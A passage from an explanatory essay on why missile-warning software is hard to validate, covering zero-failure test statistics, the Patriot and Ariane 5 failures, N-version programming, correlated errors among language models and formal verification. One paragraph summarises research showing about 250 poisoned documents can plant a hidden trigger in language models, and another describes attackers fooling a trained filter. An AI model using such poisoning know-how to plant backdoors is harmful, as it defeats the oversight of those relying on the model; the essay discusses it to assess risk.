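A separate kind of sensor can change the odds far more. Suppose a radar confirms every real attack but, by coincidence, only one in 1,000 false infrared warnings. If the errors are independent, the odds of 1 to 400 become 1,000 to 400, or about a 71 percent chance that the warning is real. If a crisis made an attack 100 times as likely without changing the rate of false warnings, a warning that passed the filter would have a 20 percent chance of being real, even before any radar confirmed it.

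### What a test with no misses can show

The claim that the filter discarded no real events has its own statistical limit. Suppose the filter misses a fraction *p* of launches, and each launch is an independent test. The chance that it catches all of *n* launches is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest miss rate that is reasonably consistent with a perfect score, set this chance to 5 percent:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

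Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After *n* tests without a failure, they can say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*.

The study had more than 100,000 tracks, but only the real launches among them can show how often the filter misses one. If the study had the same mix as ordinary operations, with one real event for every 1,200 false ones, about 83 of its tracks were real launches. With none of them missed, the exact formula gives an upper limit of 3.5 percent on the miss rate, or about one launch in 28. The true rate may be far lower, but 83 launches are too few to show that.

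The developers may have used a different mix. They had years of archived tracks, and it would have made sense to include every launch they could find. With 10,000 real launches, the same perfect score would put the limit at 0.03 percent. The number of real launches in the study is therefore the most important figure that the Space Force has not published.

The danger of a 3.5 percent miss rate would depend on the attack. If Russia fired 200 missiles and the filter missed each one independently at that rate, it would discard about seven and pass the rest, so the attack would still be obvious. The danger is much greater if an attack begins with a single missile, or if the filter misses a whole type of missile. In the second case the misses are not independent, and the average miss rate could be low even if the filter missed every missile of that type.

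To show that the filter misses fewer than one launch in 10,000, the military would need about 30,000 launches without a miss, by the rule of three. The official figures imply 5.4 real events a month, or about 65 a year, so collecting 30,000 would take about 460 years.

That estimate depends on the launch rate it uses, and newer figures are much higher. www1.ru (2025), a Russian news site, relayed a Defense Ministry statement that Russia's forces had detected more than 1,300 launches of ballistic missiles and space rockets that year by early October. At that pace, 30,000 launches would take about 17 years. Hayes reports that American crews detect six to 20 missiles in an uneventful shift. Even at one such shift a day, reaching 30,000 would take 4 to 14 years.

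Six missiles in a shift is hard to reconcile with five real events in a month. War accounts for some of the gap. *Seconds Matter* (Ayre, 2026) reports that more than 150 missiles flew toward Israel within hours in April 2024, and American crews tracked nearly 200 in another Iranian attack that October. At five events a month, the October attack alone matched about three years of real events. The Space Force may also have counted a whole salvo as one event, or counted only certain kinds of launch. Either way, the 460-year figure illustrates how slowly evidence accumulates when launches are rare and should not be read as a forecast.

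The rule of three assumes independent tests, so additional launches add less evidence when they are similar. When one country fires 200 similar missiles on the same night, a filter that recognizes the first will probably recognize nearly all of them, which makes the salvo closer to a handful of tests than to 200. Most of these missiles also had much shorter ranges than an ICBM and burned for less time, so they provide limited evidence about how the filter would perform in an attack on North America.

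The rule also depends on the labels being right. The developers used operational logs, in which crews had presumably recorded what they thought each track was. If a crew had dismissed a real launch as a fire, it would be labeled a false track. The model would learn to discard similar launches, and each one it discarded would count as a success in the study.

### Why longer testing is not enough

Two papers from 1993 explain why this problem affects all software that must almost never fail. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA, considers failure rates like those regulators expect of critical aircraft systems. By the rule of three, showing a rate of one failure in a billion hours requires 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, which would take one computer about 340,000 years, or 10,000 computers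 about 34 years. Running several different versions of a program does not shorten the testing, because engineers would need equally long tests to show that the versions fail independently.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini used Bayes' rule to reach a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. Someone who starts with no strong opinion about a program, then sees it run for a period without failing, should expect it to have about an even chance of getting through another period of the same length.

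If every miss rate from 0 to 100 percent seems equally likely at the start, then after *n* launches without a miss, the chance of no miss in the next *m* is (*n* + 1) ÷ (*n* + *m* + 1). A filter that has missed none of 83 launches therefore has a chance of 84 ÷ 167, or just over 50 percent, of missing none of the next 83, so this record is a poor basis for trusting it through a war.

Developers know something about the problem before they test a filter, including how infrared sensors work and that a rocket plume is much brighter than most false sources. Littlewood and Strigini accepted that evidence other than testing counts, such as the record of similar products and the quality of the design process. But when the required failure rate is very low, most of the confidence in a system has to come from this other evidence, which is rarely strong enough. The evidence may be even weaker for a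 trained model, because even its developers cannot easily explain why it gives a track a particular score.

A warning filter may not need to be as reliable as an aircraft's flight controls. Crews also have radars and other satellites, so a miss rate of one in 1,000 might be acceptable if those sensors would catch the launches the filter discards. Testing for that rate is practical, but the argument depends on the sensors and their software failing independently, which also needs evidence.

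### Parnas and the untested war

David Parnas, a software engineer who had advised the US Navy, made the best-known argument that nobody could test missile software properly. In 1985 he joined a panel on computing for the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan to shoot down Soviet missiles, and soon resigned. He explained why in a set of short essays, *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (1985).

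Parnas argued that large programs become dependable mainly through use, as users run into faults and engineers correct them. Missile defense software would not have this period of correction. Its designers could not know exactly what the enemy's weapons and decoys would look like, and they could not stage a full nuclear attack to find out. A real attack would be over before anyone could repair the program. He concluded that the country could never have good reason to trust the software.

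The rest of the panel disagreed. In its December 1985 report, it accepted that a single, tightly coordinated program would be too complex, but proposed many loosely connected groups of defenses instead. It argued that engineers could test one group thoroughly and infer how the whole would behave. Solomon Buchsbaum, an executive at Bell Laboratories, compared the system to the American telephone network, which was large, spread out and very reliable.

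The telephone comparison supports Parnas's argument as much as it weakens it. Millions of people used the network every day, so its engineers had constant evidence of how it performed under real conditions. The panel's proposal was stronger, because small, separate parts are easier to test. But an enemy would attack all the parts at once, and the same mistaken assumption about its decoys could make every group fail. In 1988, Congress's Office of Technology Assessment took a view closer to Parnas's, judging that there was a significant probability of catastrophic software failure the first time the system was used in battle.

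A warning system operates every day, an advantage that missile defense lacked in 1985. DVIDS's *Missile Warning Center Passes the Watch in Change of Command Ceremony* lists the conflicts that have kept American crews busy, including those in Ukraine, Iran and the Red Sea. The center also gave the first notification during the 2025 fighting between India and Pakistan, which are both nuclear-armed. This daily use would give crews a good chance of noticing if the filter failed to recognize common missiles.

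Parnas's argument still applies to the parts of the job that daily use does not test. No crew has seen hundreds of ICBMs rise at once while an enemy jams communication links and attacks the satellites. The Space Force is trying to narrow this gap. Project Paladin, a runner-up in the same 2022 competition, would put a spacecraft in orbit to recreate scenarios for sensors and crews. This would be more realistic than feeding invented data into a computer, but its designers would still have to guess what an attack would look like.

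### The Patriot clock error, 1991

The American Patriot air defense system shows how a program can pass many tests that all leave out the same condition. On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. A Patriot battery was defending the area but did not fire. GAO's 1992 report *Patriot Missile Defense* traced the failure to the system's clock.

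The computer counted time in tenths of a second and multiplied the count by 0.1 to get seconds. A computer that works in binary cannot store 0.1 exactly, just as nobody can write one third exactly as a decimal. The Patriot's 24-bit registers cut the number short by about 0.000000095. That error was tiny, but the computer multiplied it by a count that kept growing. After 100 hours of operation, the count had reached 3.6 million:

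3,600,000 × 0.000000095 ≈ 0.34 seconds

A Scud travels more than half a kilometer in that time. After the Patriot's radar detected an object, the software filtered out false tracks by calculating where a missile should appear next and searching only that region, which GAO calls the range gate. At Dhahran, the timing error put the gate in the wrong place. The radar found nothing there, so the software treated the detection of a real missile as a false track.

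The designers had expected the Patriot to move often and run for only a few hours at a time. After eight hours, the error was less than 0.03 seconds and the missile would still be inside the gate. Engineers could have run a thousand eight-hour tests without seeing a failure, and the rule of three would then have put the failure rate below about 0.3 percent with 95 percent confidence. That bound would have been correct for eight-hour runs, but it would not have applied to a battery that had been on for 100 hours.

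Israeli users noticed the drift two weeks before the attack. The Army warned its crews against "very long run times" but did not tell them how long the system could safely run. Restarting it would have reset the clock. Corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the missile struck.

### When launches stop resembling the archive

The Patriot failed because it was used in the Gulf in a way its designers had not planned or tested for. The corresponding problem in machine learning is called distribution shift, where the data a model processes in use differs from the data it was trained and tested on. Trained models are especially vulnerable to this because all their behavior comes from examples.

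Even a small difference between test sets can change a program's score. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Benjamin Recht and colleagues built a new test set for programs that identify objects in photographs. They followed the original test set's procedure as closely as they could, but the programs' accuracy still fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. Models have improved much since then, and the programs that did better on the original photographs generally did better on the new ones too. Still, a program's exact score on one test set may not be the score to expect in use.

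A filter trained on the SBIRS archive faces larger changes than that with the next generation of high-orbit satellites, whose sensors GAO expects to be more sensitive. Stengel told C4ISRNET that greater sensitivity produces more false tracks, which is one reason he thinks crews need the filter. But some of the new false tracks will come from sources too faint for the old sensors to detect, so the archive has no examples of them.

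The planned satellites in low orbit differ even more. They move quickly over the ground and can observe any one area for only about ten minutes. GAO notes that this motion makes it harder to separate a target from the background. The Pentagon plans at least 300 to 500 of these satellites, orders a new group every two years and expects each to last about five years. A filter that used their data would therefore regularly receive data from new hardware, and a perfect score on an old group would be only indirect evidence of how well it would work on the next.

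Software changes can have the same effect. The filter's designers planned to add it to the existing ground system without disturbing the programs that processed the satellite data. If FORGE forms tracks differently from those programs, it could give the filter a slightly different speed or altitude for a missile than the archive records for similar missiles. An upgrade to the processing could therefore make the filter less reliable, even if engineers confirm that the upgrade works correctly.

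New weapons are the hardest change to prepare for. GAO reports that current satellites cannot easily detect, identify or track hypersonic missiles, which fly lower than ballistic warheads. Stengel said that developers must add new foreign weapons to the training scenarios. They can do this only after learning about a weapon, so the filter may have to classify the weapon's first launches without having trained on any examples. Retraining also produces a new model, which may fail to recognize older missiles even if the previous model recognized them.

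### Simulated launches and deliberate deception

Developers can fill gaps in the archive with simulations, which are the only source of examples of a mass nuclear attack. A physics program calculates how a missile would move and how bright its plume would look from orbit, then produces thousands of artificial tracks.

A model trained on simulated data may learn details that exist only in the simulation. Nathan Inkawhich and colleagues (2021) studied a similar problem in *Bridging a Gap in SAR-ATR*. They trained models to identify military vehicles from simulated radar images, then tested them on real ones. Differences between the simulated and real images made identification difficult at first, but they reached over 95 percent accuracy by changing the training methods and combining several models.

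Simulation can therefore be useful, but the researchers knew how well it had worked only because they had real images to test on. Nobody has real tracks of a mass attack. If the same simulator produces both the training and test data, any mistake in it will appear in both, and the model can score perfectly while being wrong about real missiles.

An enemy can also cause a distribution shift on purpose. The rule of three assumes that launches are random draws from a stable population, but an attacker chooses how to attack. A government that knew or guessed how a filter worked could look for the rare launch the filter would miss. Even a miss rate of one in 10,000 would offer little protection if the attacker could find that one case and repeat it. The attacker could also create many false tracks to overwhelm the crews, who might respond by raising the threshold.

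Physics limits this kind of deception. A large rocket gives off enormous heat, and its designers cannot change its acceleration much without losing range or payload. Demonstrations of how to fool an image classifier usually alter a few pixels in a photograph, which is far easier than disguising an ICBM. But an attacker can succeed without hiding the missile if its track looks enough like something the filter has learned to reject.

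An attacker could also tamper with the filter's training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Alexandra Souly and colleagues (2025) planted a hidden trigger in language models of very different sizes. About 250 altered documents were enough in each case, although the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. This undermines the assumption that a few bad examples among 100,000 good ones will have no effect, though the finding may not carry over to missile tracks, and the SBIRS archive is much harder to reach than the public internet.

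Foreign governments already supply part of the archive without breaking into any computer, because most of the real tracks come from their launches. A country could test a missile on one kind of path for years and use another in war. Every label in the archive would be correct, but the filter would have learned to recognize that missile by a path it doesn't take in war.

### Checking what the filter discards

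Operators can check whether a filter in use has started to miss launches by having people examine a random sample of the tracks it rejects, but a sample of a few hundred would usually fail to reveal even a total failure. At the published rates, the filter would reject about 5,200 false tracks a month. If it failed so badly that it also rejected all five or so real launches, only about one rejected track in 1,000 would be a launch. A crew that examined 300 rejected tracks at random would then have a 73 percent chance of finding no launches and wrongly passing the filter.

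A far more effective test would compare the filter's output with launches known from other sources. Governments announce most space launches in advance, radars detect many missiles independently, and news reports confirm others. Testers could check whether the filter passed each of these launches. They could also run the filter alongside the crews for a year or more without letting it hide any tracks, and investigate every disagreement between the filter and a crew member. Crews would then still label every track, and later retraining would need those labels. If the filter hid the tracks it rejected, nobody would label them, and future models would learn from an archive that the present one had already sorted.

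Such a trial needs testers who are independent of the developers, and the Pentagon now has fewer of them. Its operational testing office, which oversaw 173 weapon programs in 2025, has lost staff since May of that year. Officials there told GAO that the cuts increase the risk of delivering systems with undocumented shortfalls. It is not public whether the SBIRS filter is among the 173 programs. Even well-staffed testers could only use launches that someone had detected another way, so their list would omit any missile that was also absent from radar data and news reports.

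## Run-time checks and backup systems, and why they fail together

Testing a warning system before it enters service cannot catch a chip that wears out a year later or a cable that picks up electrical noise. Engineers therefore add checks that run while the system is working and backup equipment that takes over when a check finds a fault. Most of these checks use few resources and are very good at catching the faults their designers anticipated. They pass a faulty system mainly when an error arises before the check begins, or when one mistake affects both the system and its check.

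### Codes that detect altered messages

The simplest check on a message is a parity bit. The sender adds one bit to each group of bits so that the number of 1s is always even. If noise flips one bit, the receiver counts an odd number of 1s and rejects the group, but if noise flips two, the count is even again and the receiver accepts the corrupted group.

A cyclic redundancy check is much stronger. The sender treats the message as one binary number, divides it by a number fixed in advance, and attaches the remainder as a check code. The receiver repeats the division and compares the remainders. With a 32-bit code, a randomly scrambled message has about 1 chance in 4 billion of matching.

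Real systems use a special binary arithmetic for this, but ordinary decimal division shows the limits of the protection. Suppose the message is a four-digit count of missiles and the fixed number is 97. The true count is 0000, which leaves a remainder of 0, so the correct code is 00. If an error changes the count to 0200, the receiver divides 200 by 97 and gets a remainder of 6 instead of 0.

| Where 0000 becomes 0200 | Code attached | Receiver calculates | Result |
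|---|---|---|---|
| On the line, after the sender adds the code | 00 | 06 | Rejected |
| In the sender, before it calculates the code | 06 | 06 | Accepted |
| In the sender, but the code came from the data's source | 00 | 06 | Rejected |

In the middle row, the sender has calculated a correct code for the wrong number. NORAD's message tracing covered this gap after June 1980. A longer code would not catch the error. The code itself can reveal the change only if the computer that first produced the count calculates the code and every later device passes it on unaltered.

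### The end-to-end argument

Computer scientists call the general form of this rule the end-to-end argument. In *End-to-End Arguments in System Design*, Saltzer, Reed and Clark (1984) argued that only the programs at the two ends of a communication system can fully check that the data arrived correctly. Checks along the way can reduce the number of errors, but they cannot replace the final check.

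"End-to-End Arguments in System Design" describes a network at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that checked every packet of data on each hop between gateways, the computers that linked the local networks. Programmers assumed that these checks made transmission reliable. But one gateway occasionally swapped two neighboring bytes while copying data in its memory, about once in every million bytes. Each hop's check began after the copying, so it did not detect the swaps. Over time, the fault corrupted source files of an operating system, and their owners had to repair them by comparing them with old printed listings.

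After a file transfer, the receiving computer can easily check for errors by reading back the file it has stored, recalculating the code and comparing it with the original. A warning center's output is harder to check because the center turns many sensor readings into a count of missiles. A code attached at the radar cannot verify that count, because the radar never sent it. To check the count, the receiving command post would have to repeat the calculation from the original readings. The direct satellite feeds of 1980 made this possible for some sensors.

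Even a perfect end-to-end check detects only errors introduced after the data originate. The infrared readings that caused the Soviet false alarm of 1983 could have reached Moscow unaltered and passed such a check.

### Plausible numbers, live lines and faulty sensors

A range check rejects values that should be impossible. The Soviet Union had about 1,400 ICBM launchers in 1980, so a limit set at that number would have stopped the false reports of 2,020 ICBMs, but not the reports of 200 submarine missiles and 220 ICBMs. Consistency checks compare related values, such as the total on the screen and the number of separate tracks. They catch a stray digit in the total, but not a complete set of false tracks like the 1979 test scenario.

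A heartbeat is a routine message that shows a device or line is still working. NORAD's constant line tests served this purpose. Heartbeats can continue normally while the data are wrong, because sending one uses only a small part of the system. Saltzer and colleagues made a similar point about the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. It confirmed that each message had reached the destination computer, but users needed to know whether that computer had acted on it.

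Agahi proposed using trained models to check the sensors themselves. Such a model learns a sensor's normal output, predicts the next readings, and raises an alarm when the real ones differ too much. There appear to be no public results from testing this method on missile warning sensors.

An attack is also abnormal. Hundreds of rocket plumes at once would be unlike anything in an infrared satellite's archive, and a model trained in peacetime might report them as a sensor fault, giving officers a reason to dismiss a real attack. The opposite error can occur when a sensor fails slowly. If engineers keep retraining the model on recent data, it will learn the fault as part of normal operation. Checking the sensor against something known, such as a star of steady brightness, avoids both problems, though it tests only how well the sensor measures that star.

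### The arithmetic of redundancy

Since every check misses some errors, engineers usually add more than one. Suppose two checks each miss 1 error in 100. If their misses are independent, both will miss 0.01 × 0.01 of the errors, or 1 in 10,000. If instead half of the errors that get past one check also get past the other, the pair will miss 1 in 200. The second check then halves the number of missed errors, whereas an independent check would cut it by a factor of 100.

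Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula. If the checks miss fractions *p*₁ and *p*₂ of errors, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, then

both miss = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) × √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

For two checks that each miss 1 in 100, this gives:

| Correlation | Both miss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 10,000 |
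| 0.01 | about 1 in 5,000 |
| 0.1 | about 1 in 900 |
| 0.5 | about 1 in 200 |
| 1 | 1 in 100 |

A correlation of 0.01 would be very hard to notice in testing, yet it doubles the number of errors that get past both checks. Small correlations matter more when the checks are better. If each check missed only 1 error in 1,000, the same correlation would make both checks miss the same error 11 times as often as they would if they failed independently.

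Adding more checks does not solve this. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves that, in a simple statistical model of voting, correlated errors give the majority vote a minimum error rate that extra voters cannot reduce. By its formula, if each voter is right 90 percent of the time and the correlation underlying their errors is 0.5, that minimum is about 3.5 percent.

### An identical backup: Ariane 5

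In a common-cause failure, one fault or shared mistake defeats several supposedly independent parts. Identical backups are especially vulnerable, as the European Space Agency (ESA) learned on 4 June 1996, when its first Ariane 5 rocket destroyed itself less than a minute after lift-off.

The Ariane 5 rocket had two units for measuring its motion and orientation, with the same hardware and software. One guided the rocket while the other ran alongside, ready to take over. Both ran a function inherited from Ariane 4 that Ariane 5 did not need after lift-off. According to BTW Media's account of the inquiry board's findings, this function converted a 64-bit number related to the rocket's horizontal motion into a signed 16-bit integer. On Ariane 5's faster path, the number exceeded 32,767, the largest value such an integer can hold.

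On Ariane 501, the software in a guidance unit detected the error and shut the unit down, as its specification required. The backup was processing the same motion with the same program, so both units failed, about one data cycle apart. The flight computer then treated diagnostic output from a failed unit as flight data and swung the engine nozzles sharply, which broke up the rocket. ESA's *Ariane 501 Presentation of Inquiry Board report* quotes the board's conclusion that guidance was lost "due to specification and design errors" in the units' software.

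The error check worked here, but the response to it made sense only for a random hardware fault in one unit, not for a design error in both. One remedy in ESA's *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations* was that no sensor should stop sending "best-effort data". A missile-warning system would also need to label such data clearly as coming from a malfunctioning sensor, since poor readings presented as good ones could cause a false alarm.

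After 1980, NORAD was adding an automatic backup that would switch missile warning from the primary computer to a secondary one whenever the primary failed, according to Hart and Goldwater. This helps when a computer stops, but in June 1980 the equipment kept running and sent wrong numbers. To trigger the switch, something would first have had to detect that the numbers were wrong.

### Twenty-seven programs for one task

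If identical programs fail together, one remedy is to have separate teams write different ones and use the result that most of the programs produce. Engineers call this N-version programming, where N is the number of programs. It can be very reliable only if the versions fail independently.

In their 1986 paper *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested that assumption with a task close to missile warning. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program to decide whether radar echoes came from a threat and whether to launch an interceptor. The students could not discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass 200 test cases. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more and compared the results with those of a separate, heavily tested program.

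Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1 percent of the cases. But two or more failed together on 1,255 cases, about ten times as many as expected if their failures were independent. Eight failed together on two of those cases.

Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is equivalent in exact mathematics but not with a computer's limited precision. More than one programmer forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle they form is 180 degrees. The shared failures involved programs from both universities, so a common teacher does not explain them. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so different people go wrong in the same places.

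Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of the method at the University of California, Los Angeles, and several of his former students called the experiment's programming process casual and its testing inadequate. They argued that a more disciplined process would have removed most of the faults. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs had failed less often than the programs in those of the critics' own experiments that reported failure rates. They added that a NASA-led study of 20 programs, which used a method closely related to the critics', had also found that failures were not independent.

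The reply is convincing on independence, because the critics offered no statistical test showing that the programs failed independently. The critics' concern about scale is harder to dismiss. The longest program had 1,004 lines, far fewer than a real warning system, and Knight and Leveson had cautioned that the result might not extend to other applications.

Forty years later, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. The study made 69 attempts using five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 passed the initial 200 cases.

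| Per million test cases | Students, 1986 | AI agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Cases where two or more failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Same, if failures were independent | about 126 | about 115 |
| Average failures, one program | about 700 | 387 |
| Average failures, three programs voting | about 40 | 131 |

The AI agents wrote more programs without errors, but voting helped them less. To find the smallest circle containing three points, many agents made the same mistake of drawing the circle that passes through all three, which is often larger. Writing the programs in different languages did not help much. In 81 of the 146 cross-language pairs where both programs failed at least once, the two failed on exactly the same cases.

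Shared mistakes explain why about 68 percent of the possible voting groups of three never failed, while the others failed about 416 times on average. If only one member of a group had made a mistake, the other two outvoted it, but if two had made the same mistake, their wrong answer won the vote.

### AI models that give the same wrong answer

Programs that check other programs' output can fail together, just as separately written programs can. A military that used two AI models to judge the same warning would learn little from their agreement if the models tended to make the same mistakes.

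Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured this tendency on two large sets of multiple-choice questions. On one set, answered by 71 models, when two models were both wrong they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the other, answered by 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models from different companies. More accurate models may therefore make fewer mistakes but have a larger proportion of them in common.

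These figures measure how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong. Models can also agree because some wrong answers are more plausible than others, or because the answer key is wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found seven questions on which at least 36 of 37 models gave the same supposedly wrong answer, and traced such agreement to flaws in the test.

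Later studies measured how shared errors affect a vote. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 15 models voting together scored 84.3 percent, less than the best single model's 90.5 percent. For 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the others often outvoted it. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences were related. Their average correlation was 0.39, so the nine votes carried about as much information as two independent ones. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent.

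Kohli counted a judgment as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 people, and many of the sentences were ambiguous, so some of these shared errors may have been reasonable readings. But people had between four and nearly six effective votes by the same measure, so ambiguity cannot account for the whole difference.

Measuring models in pairs can also understate how often a larger group fails together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models, including several of the strongest public ones at the time, on a set of mathematics problems. All 67 failed on the same 5.2 percent of the problems, more than twice what the correlations between pairs predicted. The estimate rests on only 17 problems, but even the low end of its plausible range, 3 to 8 percent, is above the prediction.

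Buying models from different suppliers is a weaker remedy than it seems. Gorbett and colleagues had pairs of models judge whether statements were true. With one method of reading the models' internal activity, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With another method, that share rose slightly. Each model's accuracy mattered more than its family.

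They also tried a consistency check that needs no answer key. They asked each model about a statement and its opposite, such as whether 61 is larger than 72 and whether it is smaller. Two models that accept both statements must share an error, because one of the statements is false. But the check cannot expose a model that accepts the false statement and rejects the true one, because its answers are consistent. An AI filter that classified a rising missile as a falling satellite without contradicting itself would pass for the same reason.

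### Would AI weaken dual phenomenology?

These results apply only loosely to missile warning. Language models train on overlapping text and, in these studies, answered identical questions, whereas an infrared filter and a radar filter would process different measurements. Sharing software would not make a sunlit cloud reflect a radar pulse. But if the military used trained models for both filters, their errors could still become linked, even though the sensors measure different things.

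The labels in the training data are one possible link between failures of the radar and satellite filters. Developers might decide which archived radar tracks were real launches by checking whether the satellites had detected a launch at that time. If the satellites had missed one, its radar track could be labeled false, and the radar model would learn to reject the launches that satellites miss. Simulations could have a similar effect. If developers simulated a new missile for both filters from one intelligence estimate of its speed and path, an error in that estimate would affect both.

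A common supplier could also build both filters on the same model or software library, then send a faulty update to both on the same day. Having two contractors would not rule this out. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87 percent of the questions both got wrong, though they knew of no publicly stated connection between the two. Designers might also give the radar model the satellite's result as an input, to help it search the right part of the sky. If that input also affected the radar model's confidence, the radar's confirmation would partly repeat the satellite's report.

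Flaws shared by both filters would probably weaken protection against missed missiles more than protection against false alarms. A false alarm can pass both filters only if something produces a suspicious reading in each sensor at about the same time and place, or if the fault lies in software that handles both. The physical difference between the sensors therefore still gives good protection against false alarms. But a real missile produces readings in both sensors, and if both filters have learned to reject that type, neither will alert the crew.

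If two filters each discard 1 launch in 100, and their misses have a correlation of 0.26, the figure Gorbett and colleagues found for models from different families, both will discard the same launch about 1 time in 370. If their misses were independent, that would happen 1 time in 10,000. No one has published the correlation for warning filters, and it could be much lower. The military could estimate it by running both filters on the same launches and counting how often both fail, preferably with many difficult cases, since ordinary launches would produce few misses to compare.

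### What diversity still buys

Separately written programs can still be worth having. Three of the 1986 programs voting together failed about 17 times less often than one alone, though they would have failed several hundred times less often if their failures had been independent. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller benefit for programs written by AI. Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44 percent of the gain expected if they had failed independently. When one model wrote all the versions, that share fell below 30 percent.

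The type of difference matters more than the number of versions. In that study, changing the model helped far more than changing the programming language or the instructions. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, chose groups of five models whose responses differed most in structure, as measured by how poorly the responses compressed together. These groups gave about 10% fewer wrong answers than equally capable groups. That gain is useful, but the models' errors were still far from independent. A warning system could probably gain more by running a trained filter beside a simple fixed rule, since the rule would not inherit mistakes from the training data. Both would still fail if the tracking software calculated the wrong speed.

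Designers also have to decide what happens when two versions disagree. Knight and Leveson described a Swedish railway system that turned the signals red if its two programs gave different results, and an Airbus A310 control system that disconnected itself, relying on backup procedures for a safe landing. A missile warning system has no such safe default, so people have to examine the disagreement.

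The number of disagreements between two filters is a poor guide to how well they are working. If each filter independently misjudged 1 event in 100, they would disagree on about 130 of the 6,500 events that American crews were tracking each month. If half of each filter's errors were shared, they would disagree on only 65. The crews would have less work and might think the filters had improved, but the errors made by both filters would have risen from fewer than one a month to more than 30.

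## How a program can be proved correct and still fail

Testers can try only some of the inputs a warning program might receive, and a backup can fail on the same input as the program it backs up. Formal verification does better in one respect, because a proof covers every possible input at once. It establishes a statement of this form:

If assumptions A hold, program P meets specification S.

Suppose a program counts the tracks that a filter has marked as missiles. It starts with a total of 0, goes through the tracks one by one, and adds 1 for each marked track. The specification requires the final total to equal the number of marked tracks. The proof first shows that the total is correct before the program has read any tracks, because it is 0. It then shows that if the total is correct after some number of tracks, it will also be correct after the next one, because the program adds 1 if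 that track is marked and nothing otherwise. So the total is correct for a list of any length, including lists that no tester would try. Engineers write such proofs in a formal language, and a program called a proof assistant checks each step.

The number on the screen could still be wrong. The specification does not require the marks to be right, so a total of 0 satisfies it even if the filter rejects every missile. The proof also assumes that the total can always grow by 1, but a total stored as a signed 16-bit integer cannot grow past 32,767, the limit that Ariane 5's guidance software exceeded. The proof assistant might have a bug and accept an invalid proof. Or the compiler might translate the program into the wrong processor instructions, so that the computer runs a different program from the one in the proof.

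### What a specification leaves out

A gap in the specification is hard to notice because the proof still passes. *IronSpec*, by Goldweber, Yu and colleagues, illustrates this with a program that sorts a list of numbers. The specification requires that no number in the output be larger than the one after it. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, because an empty list has no numbers out of order.

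To fix this, the specification must also require the output to contain the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times. A specification can also be too strict. If it required the output to be both identical to the input and in order, no program could meet it for an unsorted list. That mistake is less dangerous, because the proof fails and the developers start looking for the reason.

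Fixing one gap in a specification can leave another. In *The Limits of Correctness*, Smith (1985) imagines a program that must split a number C into two factors, A and B. The specification requires only that A × B = C. Given 14, the program returns 1 and 14. The programmer adds a rule that neither factor may be 1, and the program returns −1 and −14.

A specification for missile warning could fail in the same way. Suppose it requires every alert to come from a track that meets the criteria for a missile. A program that never raises an alert satisfies this requirement. If the specification instead requires an alert for every track that meets the criteria, a program that raises an alert for every track satisfies it. The specification needs both requirements. It also needs a deadline, because without one the program could raise the alert after the missile had landed.

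Experienced engineers also write faulty specifications. Goldweber and colleagues examined the specifications of six real verified systems, including an Amazon encryption library, and found ten bugs, at least one in each system. They also cite a financial program that its developers had verified and put into use. In January 2022 its owner, Notional Finance, found that the program allowed double spending. Part of the specification ruled nothing out, and manual inspection had missed this.

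One of their methods makes the specification slightly stricter and reruns the existing proof. If the proof still passes, the program does something that the original specification did not require, and a developer has to decide whether the specification should require it. The method compares the specification with the program, so it may find nothing if both have the same gap. It would not have helped the designers of the 1960 radar system, who had left the Moon out of both.

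### Sixteen bugs around three proved systems

False assumptions were the main problem found by the best-known study of bugs in verified software, *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017). Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues reviewed the code of three research systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, which keep copies of data consistent on several servers. They also ran tests that imitated network and disk faults, and found 16 bugs in total.

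| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
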